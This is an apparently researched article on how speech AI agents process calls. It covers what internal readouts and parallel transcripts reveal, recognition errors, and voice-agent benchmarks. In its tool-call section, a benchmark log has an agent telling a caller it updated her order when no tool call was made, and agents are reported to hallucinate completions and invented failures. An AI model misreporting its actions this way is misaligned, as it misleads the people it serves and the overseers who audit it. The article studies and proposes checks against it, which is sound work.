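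The zero scores suggest that the model could no longer give a usable answer at all. Sentiment has only two possible answers, so a model that had lost the speaker's words but could still reply would be right about half the time by guessing. Billa applied the erasure at every step, including while the model was writing its reply, and a model needs text directions to write text. The experiment shows that these directions are essential, but it doesn't separate their role in understanding speech from their role in producing an answer. Erasure is also not very precise. Removing the two directions for pitch and loudness did more damage on the first three tasks than removing 159 random ones, perhaps, as Billa suggests, because of quirks in the synthetic voices. All these methods also miss information that a model stores in a nonlinear form.

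Later work supports the basic finding in models closer to those in voice agents. The models Billa tested, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio, answered in text. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models with about 3 billion parameters that take in and produce speech and had not been trained to transcribe. In one model, the first few and last few layers worked mainly with units of sound, while the layers in between strongly favoured text. With the logit lens, the spoken word was among the ten most likely tokens at some layer for 62% of words in synthetic prompts and 72% in natural speech.

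The effect was strong only in models that started from a trained text model and were then trained on speech and text mixed within the same sentence. A version trained on both, but never mixed within a sentence, reached under 4%. Internal transcription is therefore common under current training methods but not inevitable in speech models. Sternberg and colleagues add that they have not shown that the models use the transcribed text to reply.

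### Why internal text is not yet a record

Billa checked whether the text inside Ultravox was good enough to work from by extracting it at the last layer tested and giving it to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B, Ultravox's backbone. If the internal text were a full transcript, this copy should have answered as Ultravox did.

On news topics, the copy agreed with Ultravox with a kappa of 0.94, slightly higher than the agreement between Ultravox and the cascade with Whisper. On sentiment, kappa was 0.14, and the copy's accuracy was 51%, no better than chance, while Ultravox scored 84%. On common-sense questions, kappa was 0.25. A few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic, but a review's sentiment may depend on a single "not", which the readout easily loses.

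A caller's instructions are much more like the sentiment task. "Cancel it" and "don't cancel it" share a topic, and a record that confuses them is useless. Names, dates and amounts are just as easily garbled. In one of Billa's examples, the speaker mentioned the House of Commons on April 27th, 1992, and the text inside Ultravox read "the House of Commons in July".

The readout can also contain words that nobody spoke. When Sternberg and colleagues played a model the words "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the token "London" appeared in the readout before anyone had said it. The model was predicting the next word, and the logit lens does not distinguish a prediction from a word in the audio. In another case, the speaker said "lime" but the internal text ended up as "line". An auditor could not tell from the readout alone which words came from the caller.

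In larger models, the internal content may not be a transcript. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-Omni, a 30-billion-parameter model, and found concepts more than wording. For a clip about a president who had to resign, the model's attempt at a transcript was gibberish, but the logit lens readings from its middle layers included "water", "gate", "scandal" and "Nixon". Across 948 clips, about 38% of the top readings were in Chinese, although the clips and questions were in English. The readings also included things a transcript would omit, such as a speaker's frustration.

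Fan and colleagues tested whether the model used this content. They took ten clips that it answered correctly with the audio and wrongly without it, and copied hidden states from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the early layers restored all ten correct answers, copying the middle layers restored nine, and copying only the last layers restored none. The model had evidently drawn what it needed from the audio before the last layers.

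Such readings could be useful for monitoring even if they can't serve as a transcript. Fan and colleagues suggest checking whether tool calls, refusals and fabrications are visible inside a speech agent before it acts, but they have not yet tried it. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which a business can save if it runs an open model but not if it uses a closed model such as GPT-Live through an API. Only the developer of a closed model could produce this kind of evidence, unless the model is trained to write a transcript before it answers.

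### Whether the models use tone

Billa's probes found pitch and loudness throughout Ultravox, but erasing them lowered its scores by only 3.1 points on emotion and 4.0 on sarcasm. Billa takes this as a sign that the model retains the sound of the voice without using it much, and attributes this more to training than to architecture. Peng and Nuchged (2026) came to a similar view of four other models in *Represented but Ignored*. Information about intonation was usually still present in the late layers, but it only partly affected the response.

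Earlier behavioural tests had suggested the same thing. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave models recordings of actors reading neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", in different emotional tones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the emotion correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 16.9% for always choosing the most common emotion. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, every model did worse than that strategy.

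Giving a speech model a transcript along with the audio can make it perform worse. Qwen2.5-Omni's score on the neutral sentences fell from 34.0% to 19.8% when it also received the words in writing. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026), Billa gave models audio and written text that contradicted each other and told them to trust the audio. GPT-4o still followed the text in 23.2% of cases, compared with 0.9% when a transcript replaced the audio and the model chose between two texts. If a developer feeds a parallel transcript back to the speech model, errors in the transcript may therefore override correct audio.

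In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested how GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni, all commercial speech-to-speech systems, made decisions in live conversations. In one scenario, the system was an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who insisted, while crying, that nothing was wrong. Each system ended the call routinely in all five attempts. The systems also approved 19 of 20 bank transfers authorised by a frightened voice. Yet when asked directly about the same opening recordings, three of the four reliably identified the distress, fear or sarcasm.

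Telling the systems not to act on words alone helped with the frightened caller, where they escalated 15 of the 20 transfers to staff, but not with the crying person, where they still closed 19 of the 20 calls. The test used synthetic voices and only three scenarios, so the rates themselves mean little.

Results were more mixed in a much larger test. For *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) wrote 183 scenarios in which the caller's words stay the same but a change in the sound requires a different tool call. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background, and the right action is to put the disconnection on hold. Mangla ran each system on the audio and again on the written words to measure how much the audio improved its actions. A system passed if its improvement was larger than a cascade's.

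Of the 23 systems that could take this test, 11 passed, including only one of the seven commercial realtime agents. Across all 28 systems in the study, the agents carried out the routine request in 41% of the calls where the sound should have stopped them. The cascade did so in 58%, so access to the audio helped somewhat. As in Bartelds and colleagues' scenarios, the agents often recognized the sound but failed to act on it. The four leading systems all identified the beeping monitor, but none placed the hold, and three scheduled the disconnection.

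On calls where the caller's emotion mattered, the four leading systems did clearly better than the cascade when their instructions included an explicit rule for responding to it, but no better without one. On emotional calls without such a rule, a text-only model given a written description of the caller's delivery chose correctly 76% of the time, while no speech model exceeded 57% from the audio alone. This supports Pappas's proposal to attach tone labels to a transcript, though Mangla wrote the descriptions from the scenario's own script, and a real labelling system would make mistakes.

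There is little evidence about full-duplex models. The one in Mangla's study, NemotronLabs VoiceChat, could not attempt the main test because it cannot take written input. It also did not beat the cascade on plain accuracy. *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) examines the hidden states of another model, Moshi, but only for information about timing. No one appears to have compared a full-duplex model with a matched cascade. For GPT-Live, the answer may depend on whether it is using a tool. Mangla counts a product as a cascade if it forwards a transcript to a text model for its tool calls, whatever its maker calls it. By that standard, GPT-Live was a cascade whenever it used a tool in the freight test, because the text model behind it was reading a transcript.

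When an agent acts mainly on the caller's words, an accurate transcript explains much of what it did. But the transcript can also omit the evidence that the agent was wrong. The recogniser in Mangla's cascade left out 35 of 36 second voices, including some that were coaching the caller, and 11 of 13 background sounds. Someone reading the transcript of the disconnection call would see that the customer agreed and the agent complied, but would have to play the recording to learn about the monitor.

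## What a transcript shows an engineer, and how it can mislead

When a voice agent books the wrong day, its engineer wants to know which part failed. In a cascade, the engineer can check the transcript, which is all the language model received of the caller's speech. If the transcript has the wrong day, the recogniser made the mistake, but if the day is right, the fault is in a later component.

### Swapping in a correct transcript

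The engineer can test that diagnosis by having someone listen to the recording and type exactly what the caller said. The engineer then gives this correct transcript, often called an oracle transcript, to the language model in place of the recogniser's version and reruns the model with nothing else changed. If the agent now books the right day, the recogniser caused the failure. If it repeats the mistake, a better recogniser would not have helped.

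Choi and colleagues included this test in their comparison of how speech models and cascades perform in noise. One of their cascades combined Whisper with a 7-billion-parameter text model and had to turn each of 591 smart-home commands into a call to one of 42 functions. A call counted as correct only if the function and all its arguments were right.

| What the text model received | Correct calls | Failures |
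|---|---|---|
| Correct transcript | 93.9% | 6.1% |
| Whisper's transcript of the quiet recordings | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Whisper's transcript with babble as loud as the speaker | 44.8% | 55.2% |

The text model fails on 6.1% of commands even with perfect input, so recognition adds about 4 percentage points to the failure rate in quiet and 49 in loud babble. The text model accounts for more than half of the failures in quiet, so an engineer improving this agent for quiet rooms should start there. In loud babble, the recogniser accounts for nearly nine in ten failures. These are net figures, because a text model occasionally succeeds with a bad transcript and fails with a good one.

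The transcripts also explain individual failures that would otherwise look bizarre. In one noisy recording, the speaker said "Turn off the screen brightness". Whisper transcribed this as "turn off this room privately", and the text model reasonably responded to those words by switching off privacy mode.

Recognition errors damaged details more than the general meaning. On a second set of home-assistant requests, with no added noise, replacing the correct transcript with Whisper's lowered accuracy in identifying the type of request from 91.2% to 82.0%, and lowered the score for details such as dates and names from 83.9 to 59.8. All these numbers come from one recogniser and one family of text models, so the split of failures would be different in another cascade.

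### When no stage can be isolated

A speech-to-speech model has no intermediate transcript for an engineer to replace. With some of these models, the engineer can type the caller's words instead of playing the audio, but the result is harder to interpret. The speech model that Choi and colleagues matched with this cascade scored 94.4% on typed commands and 90.2% on quiet audio. The 4-point drop could come from mishearing, or from the model handling speech differently from text even when it gets the words right. Hsu and colleagues found the second problem in the same model family.

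The usual substitute is to keep the task fixed and change the audio. OpenAI describes three levels of such testing for GPT-Live, which it calls crawl, walk and run. Its example is a caller who asks for a table for two at 7 p.m. on August 7, then corrects the date to August 6. At the crawl level, a synthesiser reads the request aloud. At the walk level, the agent hears a recording, preferably of a real person, and the engineer can add telephone filtering, echo or short gaps in the audio. At the run level, a simulated caller holds a whole conversation with the agent. *How to Evaluate Live & Voice Agents in ADK* (Allen, 2026) describes a similar tool from Google, in which a simulated user speaks its turns aloud.

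Suppose the agent books August 6 when it hears the synthetic voice but wrongly books August 7 when it hears the same words over a bad phone line. The sound caused the failure, though the engineer still can't tell whether the model misheard the date or missed the correction. If the agent books August 7 both times, the engineer should look first at its instructions, its tools or the model's reasoning.

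Developers can also rerun part of a stored GPT-Live call, which OpenAI calls forking. They end a reference conversation just before the point of interest, start several copies from there and play each one the same next line. The copies keep the original voice model and instructions, so forking can't test a new version of either. OpenAI recommends repeating each scenario because voice models don't respond identically every time. The result is a pass rate, which is weaker evidence about the one call that went wrong than a rerun with a corrected transcript.

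Delegation restores one boundary that an engineer can inspect, the handoff from GPT-Live to the backend. The fault is on the voice side if GPT-Live handed over the wrong task, and in the backend if the task was right but the booking is still wrong.

All of these tests start from a known script. When someone complains about a real call, the first step is to establish what the caller said, and the parallel transcript is the quickest thing to check.

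### How a parallel transcript is made

In OpenAI's Realtime API, the caller's audio collects in a buffer until the turn detector detects that the caller has finished. The server then commits the buffer as a message. The speech model starts generating its reply, and if the developer has enabled transcription, a separate recogniser starts transcribing the audio. According to OpenAI's *Realtime* reference, the server attaches the finished transcript to the caller's message but does not send it to the speech model.

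Because the two jobs run independently, an application that saves text as it arrives may put an answer before its question. Transcripts of different turns can also finish out of order. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* guide tells developers to match each transcript to its message by identifier. Transcription can fail for a turn while the conversation continues, leaving a gap in the text where the caller spoke.

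OpenAI's recommended recogniser for live audio, gpt-live-transcribe, produces text while the caller is still speaking. It has five delay settings, and a longer delay gives it more audio to use before it outputs a word. The same call can therefore produce different transcripts at different settings. The recogniser returns no confidence scores, so an engineer can't tell from the transcript which words are less reliable.

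Google's version works similarly. According to Google's *Live API* reference, the server sends the caller's transcript independently of its other messages, with no guaranteed order, while the agent's transcript is part of what the model generates. Google also offers a "smart" transcription mode that removes filler words and false starts and applies the speaker's corrections. For the caller who corrected August 7 to August 6, a smart transcript might contain only August 6. An engineer trying to work out why the agent booked the 7th would then miss the best clue, which is that the caller said that date first. Verbatim transcription is the default, and it is the better choice for transcripts kept as evidence.

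### A record of what another model heard

OpenAI describes the parallel transcript as guidance and warns developers that it "may diverge somewhat from the model's interpretation". Google's entry for the caller's transcript covers the order of messages but not whether the wording can differ from what the model understood.

Developers have found that a transcript can be wrong or incomplete even when the agent has processed the speech correctly. In the thread *Gemini Live API*, a user said "My wifi doesn't work". The transcript read "My wife isn't well", but the agent correctly responded about the wifi. Another participant later reported the same kind of problem with Gemini Live 3.8. In *Live API Input Transcription Stops After ~100 Chunks Despite Audio Processing Continuing*, a developer using older Gemini models found that the transcript stopped during long stretches of speech, although the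 agent could accurately recall what the user said after that. These are individual complaints, so they show that the mismatch happens but not how often.

In each of these cases the model was right and the transcript was wrong, which people notice because the agent's answer makes no sense beside it. The reverse is harder to catch. If the recogniser correctly writes "Tuesday" but the speech model hears "Thursday", the log shows a clear request followed by a booking for the wrong day. An engineer reading it would probably blame the model's reasoning and rewrite its instructions, even though the model had misheard the day.

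In the LiveKit forum thread *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding*, a developer posting as Royi asked how to save the transcript that the speech model itself uses. According to the reply, no such transcript exists, because the model works from the audio. The suggested alternative was to attach a separate recogniser from another company. This may record the caller's words more accurately, but it doesn't show the engineer how the speech model interpreted them.

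OpenAI's 2025 guide to transcribing with a separate request describes using the same speech model to reply and to transcribe, which is meant to narrow the gap between the transcript and what the model understood. After each turn, the application asks the model to transcribe what the caller just said, without adding the result to the conversation. In OpenAI's examples, this cost three to five times as much as ordinary transcription, or 16 to 22 times as much if the model also received the conversation so far. That context helps with a name the caller gave earlier, but it could also lead the model to replace an unclear word with one that fits the conversation. The transcript still comes from a second run with different instructions, so a model that understood "Thursday" when replying could write "Tuesday" when transcribing.

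GPT-Live has built-in transcripts, but OpenAI did not explain in announcing them how closely they follow what the voice model worked from.

### Word error rate and the word that matters

Developers usually choose a recogniser by its word error rate. To calculate it, someone compares the transcript with a correct one, adds up the substituted, deleted and inserted words, and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken.

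WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller to a pharmacy says these 20 words: "Hello, I need a refill of my blood pressure tablets, the fifteen milligram ones, before I travel on Friday, please." The recogniser gets every word right except "fifteen", which it writes as "fifty", so the dose in the transcript is more than three times the right one. With one substitution in 20 words, the WER is 1/20, or 5%.

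A second recogniser drops "hello", "the" and "please" but gets the dose right. Its WER is 3/20, or 15%, three times that of the first recogniser, yet only its transcript would be safe for a pharmacist to use. WER, the standard measure, gives every word the same weight, so an average over thousands of calls doesn't show whether the errors were in harmless words or in doses.

*Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes a stricter standard. Clinicians would decide in advance which failures are critical, and good average performance could not make up for one of them. In the paper's hypothetical example, a Somali-language agent that follows up with patients after surgery misses a warning sign, and that is enough to prevent its use. The proposal is untested, but the reasoning applies equally to a bank transfer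 or a cancelled order.

### Names and numbers

Recognisers tend to make more mistakes on the words that matter than on harmless ones. In the freight test, each of the three agents had an error rate on sums of money about twice its overall rate. *OSynth* (2026), a test of meeting transcription, sorted the errors in one set of OpenAI transcripts into six types, and names, numbers and technical terms together made up about two thirds of the errors. Giving the recogniser a list of the company's jargon recovered some of the names but did less for the numbers, which such lists rarely contain.

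*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern in the logs of telecom and retail agents, where recognition errors mainly affected names, order numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. Some customers had to repeat their phone number even after giving it in exactly the format the agent had requested. Some spelled out their names without success.

Newer dictation systems do better in good conditions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that every system it tested got names right less often than other words, but in quiet English recordings no system's gap was clearly above zero. Much of the difference came from people whispering or speaking near a fan. Deepgram's recogniser, used without its custom vocabulary, had the largest gap across all conditions, at 9.7 percentage points. Only 183 of the 10,776 words were names, so that gap added just 0.2 points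 to its WER, too little for a buyer to notice when comparing headline figures.

General knowledge helps a recogniser with rare words. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical account published in December 2026, reports that building a recogniser on a larger language model improved its performance on medications and place names. But a recogniser can't use general knowledge to determine whether a particular caller takes 15 mg or 50 mg if both doses exist.

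*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) examined 1,341 errors in the output of one recogniser. Some were obvious, such as "a cool little" for the place name Eccleshill. But 37% were deletions, which are hard to notice because the transcript doesn't show that anything is missing, and the most commonly substituted words were pronouns. A sentence with "he" in place of "she" still reads normally, but it can mislead an engineer about who made a payment.

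### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers can also hallucinate, producing fluent sentences with no basis in the audio. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained hallucinations and that roughly 38% of those cases were potentially harmful or misleading. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises their results and notes that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses. Long pauses are a symptom of aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, so the people most likely to have words invented for them may also find it hardest to dispute those words.

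Silence and noise without speech produce far higher rates. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% for the same model on a different collection of sounds. Adjusting the model's internal activations cut that to 27.3%, with little loss of accuracy on real speech. The rate therefore depends heavily on which sounds the researchers choose.

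WER does not capture text invented during silence. It divides by the number of words spoken and is undefined when there are none, so tests based on ordinary speech leave the problem out. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) argues that a plausible sentence written over silence is worse than an error message, because no later part of the system can detect that it is false.

These measurements all concern Whisper, and rates for newer commercial recognisers are hard to find. The 2026 study that catalogued 1,341 errors found only one that resembled a hallucination, a 15-word utterance transcribed twice. This suggests that hallucinations are rare when people are talking, but they still matter for voice agents because phone calls contain holds, background television and callers who walk away.

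OpenAI's original Whisper model also remains an option for parallel transcripts in the Realtime API until February 2027. The API has an optional timeout that prompts the agent to speak when the caller has been silent for too long. When the timeout triggers, the server commits the silence as the caller's turn and, if transcription is on, sends it to the recogniser. If the recogniser produces text from that silence, the log could show a sentence the caller never said, for example while they were away from the phone finding a credit card.

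### Accents

*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) cites an older study in which commercial recognisers made nearly twice as many errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English as for white speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English, and found that the gap between mainstream US English and minority accents did not reliably shrink over time. For some accents, word error rate rose by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation of a system to the next, while recognition of mainstream US English stayed reliable.

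An upgrade that improves average accuracy can therefore ruin the transcripts of a particular group of callers. If these are parallel transcripts, the calls may still go well, so the business may not find out until there is a dispute. If the business searches its transcripts to find problem calls, it will also miss more of this group's problem calls.

### Overlap and speech cut short

In the freight test, a caller said "ok" over the first words of an offer, which closed a deal at a price he had not heard. Even a transcript with every word right may not reveal this, because it can put the words in the wrong order. GPT-Live sends the caller's and the agent's text as separate fragments, each with a start and end time. These times are approximate, and according to OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* guide, they do not show exactly when a word was played. A short "yes" spoken before a price could easily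 appear after it in the transcript. No error rates appear to have been published for GPT-Live's transcripts during overlapping speech.

The agent's side of the transcript can also mislead an engineer by including words the caller never heard, since a speech model can generate a sentence faster than it plays. If the caller interrupts, an application using the Realtime API can report how many milliseconds had played. The server then cuts the audio at that point and deletes its text of the message, so that the model doesn't continue as if the caller had heard the rest. A developer who saved the text as it arrived still has the whole sentence, including the part that never played.

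GPT-Live doesn't support this correction. LiveKit, whose framework can run GPT-Live, says that when its software stops playback, the saved history keeps only the part that played, but the model's context keeps everything. The agent may later mention a fee that the caller never heard about and that isn't in the saved history, which would look like a hallucination to someone reading that history.

Callers can also hear something different from the transcript. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of complete voice agents, found that the models mispronounced codes by swapping letters or leaving out digits, so the transcript may contain the correct confirmation number while the caller writes down a wrong one. The transcript can omit sounds too, such as GPT-Live's laughter.

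### Which questions need the recording

| Question | Is the transcript enough? | If not, what to check |
|---|---|---|
| What was the call about? | Usually | |
| What text did a cascade's language model receive? | Yes | |
| What dose, amount or name did the caller give? | No | The recording |
| Did the caller say anything at all? | No | The recording |
| Did the caller agree before or after hearing the price? | No | A recording with each speaker on a separate channel |
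| Did the caller hear the whole warning? | No | A recording from the caller's end, or a log of what played |
| What did a speech-to-speech model think the caller meant? | No | What the agent repeated back or sent to a tool |

The transcript is better evidence than the recording only for the question about a cascade's language model. Even an ordinary recording may not be enough to answer the question about the warning. OpenAI's stored recordings of GPT-Live contain the agent's output audio, but an application can stop playing that audio while the model is still generating speech. The recording could then include a warning that the caller never heard.

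Few businesses can listen to every call, so they will keep using transcripts to choose which recordings to play. Searching transcripts works well for finding calls about refunds but badly for finding transcription errors, because the search term may be missing from a faulty transcript. A business that relies on transcripts should also listen to a random sample of its recordings, including enough calls from people whose accents its recogniser handles poorly.

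## Tool calls, and checking what the agent says it did

A speech-to-speech model can talk with a customer called Mei for several minutes without determining whether her name is spelled Mei, May or Mae. It has to choose a spelling to look up her account, because the lookup function compares characters. The name must therefore become text before the request is sent, even if nothing else in the call does. Order numbers, doses and dates also have to be converted to text before they can be used in a request.

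A tool call is a written record of how the agent understood the caller. It can still contain a wrong value, and the agent can tell the caller it made a tool call when it didn't.

### From a spoken name to a changed record

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) includes the full log of a call that contains both problems. Most of the researchers work at Sierra, which sells customer service agents. The caller is a language model with a synthetic voice, playing a woman called Mei Patel who phones an online shop from a busy street. Her 1,000-piece jigsaw is too hard for her child, so she wants to swap it for the easiest one. She also thinks she may have mistyped her address. The agent is Google's speech model Gemini 2.5 Flash Live.

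The agent must first identify Mei by email address or by name and ZIP code. She doesn't remember her email address, so the agent asks her to spell her name. She says "M, E, I", then starts her surname with a P, and the agent talks over her to acknowledge it. Several seconds later she says the rest of her surname, "A, T, E, L", and then the five digits of her ZIP code.

The agent now has to join the two parts of the surname and fill in three fields with Mei, Patel and 76165. It calls a function that finds customers by name and ZIP code. The shop's software returns the identifier "mei_patel_7272", and the agent tells her it has found her account.

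If the agent had entered "Patal", the function would probably have found nobody, and the agent could have asked again. A wrong value is more dangerous when it is valid. If the pharmacy stocks both 15 mg and 50 mg tablets, a request for 50 mg will go through even if the caller asked for 15 mg.

The usual protection is a read-back, in which the agent repeats the details and waits for the caller to agree. The shop's rules require one before any change to the database. The agent read out the address on file, 443 Maple Drive, and Mei corrected the number to 445. The agent then changed her profile without reading the new number back, and the number it saved happened to be right.

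Mei then asked the agent to use the new address for all her orders. This time it named one order, asked whether to go ahead, and waited for her to say "Yes, update it." The agent told her it had updated that order's address, but it had not made the tool call, so the address did not change.

A read-back can catch a wrong value, but it can't ensure that the agent then takes the action. It is also slightly less reliable than it seems with a speech-to-speech model, because the model generates the spoken sentence and the tool call separately and could say "fifteen" but send 50. Software can guard against this by comparing the number in the tool call with the number in the agent's text before submitting the request. Having the agent say "one five" after "fifteen" also helps the caller notice a mistake.

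Read-backs take time, and in Ray and colleagues' tests some wordy agents failed complex tasks because they reached the ten-minute limit. Artificial Analysis describes a newer test, τ-Entity, that lets the agent decide when a read-back is worthwhile. The agent phones a customer of a clinic, a garage or a hotel to collect one missing value, such as a medication or an email address. Each of the 200 tasks runs once with ordinary audio, once with heavy line noise and once with heavily distorted speech. The agent passes a task only if it submits the exact value all three times. That standard suits medications, because a pharmacist can't rely on an agent that gets them right only two times in three.

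### How often the task gets done

Mei's call is one of 278 tasks in τ-Voice, of which 114 concern a shop, 50 an airline and 114 a phone company. Ray and colleagues took them from an existing test for text agents. To pass, an agent must leave the database in the right state, and a language model also checks anything the agent had to tell the caller. An agent that says the right things about a refund still fails if the refund isn't in the database.

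Ray and colleagues tested three speech models, released between December 2025 and February 2026, on clean and realistic audio. The clean audio had American accents and no background noise or interruptions. The realistic audio had varied accents, traffic or television in the background, brief losses of sound, coughs, and callers who interrupted.

| Model | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
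| xAI's Grok Voice Agent | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live | 31% | 26% |

GPT-5, working in text and with time to reason, completed 85% of the same tasks. It is also a stronger model than any of the three, which may explain part of the drop from 85% to 51% that is often attributed to using speech. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, completed 54%, only three points more than Grok in clean audio. Grok completed 58% of the phone company's tasks, compared with 34% for GPT-4.1.

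The result does not favour cascades either, because Ray and colleagues did not test one. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a later article on the benchmark, acknowledges that a direct comparison is still missing.

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but the effect varied widely by model. On the shop's tasks, Grok fell from 48% to 30% when only the accents changed, while Gemini fell from 45% to 44%. Ray and colleagues treat these figures as indicative because a synthesiser produced the accents. The simulated caller also reads the agent's words as text instead of hearing them. If an agent mispronounced a confirmation code, the caller would still receive the correct one, so the test can't show whether a spoken read-back works.

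*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* tested six systems on recordings of real people, with their hesitations and false starts, using tasks that require one tool call after another. The best system, GPT-Realtime, completed 60% of the tasks. All six had trouble when speakers corrected themselves, as people often do when giving a date or an amount over the phone.

### Who made the first mistake

Two people reviewed 91 failed τ-Voice calls and labelled the first serious error in each. They agreed on 84% and settled the rest by discussion. Forty-three of the calls came from tasks that text models could do but most of the voice agents failed in clean audio. The other 48 came from tasks that most of the agents could do in clean audio but failed in realistic audio.

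| First serious error | Failures in clean audio | Failures in realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reasoned badly or took a wrong action | 13 | 16 |
| Agent misheard | 10 | 16 |
| Agent made something up | 6 | 6 |
| Agent missed speech or went silent | 1 | 4 |
| Agent ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated caller made a mistake | 9 | 5 |
| **Total** | **43** | **48** |

The agent was at fault in 79% of the first group and 90% of the second. The tasks were chosen because voice agents struggled with them, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to failed calls in general.

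The abstract for QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), a talk on the benchmark, attributes tool-calling errors to small distortions that build up, and only rarely to a single bad transcription. Mishearing has a bigger role in the labels, which mark it as the first error in 26 of the 91 calls. Both descriptions fit the step where calls most often got stuck, which was identifying the caller. The agent got a letter of a name wrong, the lookup failed, and nothing later in the call could go ahead.

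These speech models have no separate recogniser, so "misheard" here means the agent used the wrong name or detail in its reply or tool call. The tool log makes such errors unusually easy to study, because a reviewer with the recording can compare the letters the caller spoke with the letters the agent submitted, without needing a transcript of the rest of the call.

### Where scores stand in December 2026

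According to Sierra, the best score on the original test rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of the gain came from one model, xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast, which reasons before it acts and beat the previous best by 29 points. That previous best must have been the 38% in the table above, so Sierra's figures appear to be for realistic audio.

Artificial Analysis now runs a revised version, τ-Voice 2.0, with 50 tasks from each of the three businesses and a newer model playing the caller. It reruns a call if the simulated caller contradicts its instructions, which removes one source of unfair failures. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, but GPT-Realtime-1.5, an older model from the original study, completes 38.8% of the new tasks, which gives some idea of the progress. The current leaderboard lists Phonic 1.1 at 82.8%, Gemini 4 Live at 75.0%, GPT-Live with Astra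 at 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. In October, SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) claimed a record for resolving customer support calls, but four entries now score higher than Grok on this test.

Reasoning still makes a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Live completes 30.1% of the tasks in its ordinary form and 68.6% with extended thinking. GPT-Live, which delegates its tool calls, scores 59.3% with one text model behind it and 74.5% with another that also had more time to reason. GPT-Live also receives extra instructions and a different caller setting, which further qualifies its results.

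Simple errands are much easier. The ordinary version of Gemini 3.8 Live made the right final tool call in 94.6% of its eligible conversations in the Speech Agent Arena. A business therefore can't infer its own failure rate from either test unless its conversations resemble the ones tested.

Even the leader fails about one τ-Voice 2.0 task in six. *DuplexWorld* (2026), which tests full-duplex agents in six simulated settings, also reports whether an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task, which is harder. If an agent had an independent 82.8% chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed three times in a row only 57% of the time. The true figure would probably be higher, because an agent tends to pass easy tasks every time and fail hard ones repeatedly.

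### Successes and failures that never happened

When the agent told Mei it had updated her order, it produced a hallucinated outcome, which is a reported success or failure that no tool call or result supports. False failures also matter, although people usually worry about false successes. For example, an agent may tell a caller that the system is down when it never tried to use it.

| What the agent tells the caller | The log has a successful call | The log has a failed call | The log has no call |
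|---|---|---|---|
| "That's done" | Supported | False success | False success |
| "That didn't work" | Invented failure | Supported | Invented failure |

When the agent falsely reports success, the caller hangs up satisfied and may not discover the problem until a parcel goes to the wrong address. If the agent reports a failure but never tried, the caller goes without something that was available and probably blames the shop's computers. If it reports a failure but actually succeeded, the caller may phone again and end up with two bookings or two refunds.

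Customers are also less likely to complain about invented failures. A customer who was promised a refund will notice if it doesn't arrive, but one who is told that the refund system is down has no obvious reason to doubt it.

Mei's call contains a milder version of this. The agent told her that it could change the address only on pending orders, and that one of her orders was pending. Both statements were true, but they implied that it couldn't change the address on her other order. According to the task's list of correct actions, that order was also pending, and the agent should have changed its address.

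Ray and colleagues report that agents "frequently hallucinate completions", but they don't measure how often. Their closest figure is that the agent's first serious error was making something up in 12 of 91 calls (13%). This isn't a rate of hallucinated outcomes, because it includes other inventions, such as item numbers and order details, and leaves out false claims that came after an earlier mistake. It also covers only failed calls on selected tasks. They don't count invented failures separately.

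The final state of the database doesn't supply the missing rate either. If an agent fails to issue a refund, the database looks the same whether the agent lied about it, blamed an outage or forgot. To tell these apart, someone has to compare what the agent told the caller with what it did.

### Matching claims to the tool log

The comparison can follow a fixed procedure.

1. List every statement by the agent that something happened, failed or was impossible. "You're all set" counts, but questions and offers do not. Promises such as "I'll send that now" go on the list too, for checking at the end of the call.
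2. For each statement, note the action, the record it concerns and any values, such as a dose or an address.
3. Search the tool log for a matching call that returned its result before the agent made the statement.
4. Flag the statement if there is no such call, if the result contradicts it, or if the values differ.

A language model can do the first two steps, since agents phrase the same claim in many ways. Ordinary code can do most of the remaining steps by comparing fields and times. The language model may miss a claim, so a call with no flags may still contain a false claim.

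This check needs the agent's words as text, but not the caller's. A speech-to-speech agent's text stream is usually enough, but when it matters whether the caller heard the claim, the business also needs to check the playback. A business could therefore look for hallucinated outcomes without running a separate recogniser on its customers' speech.

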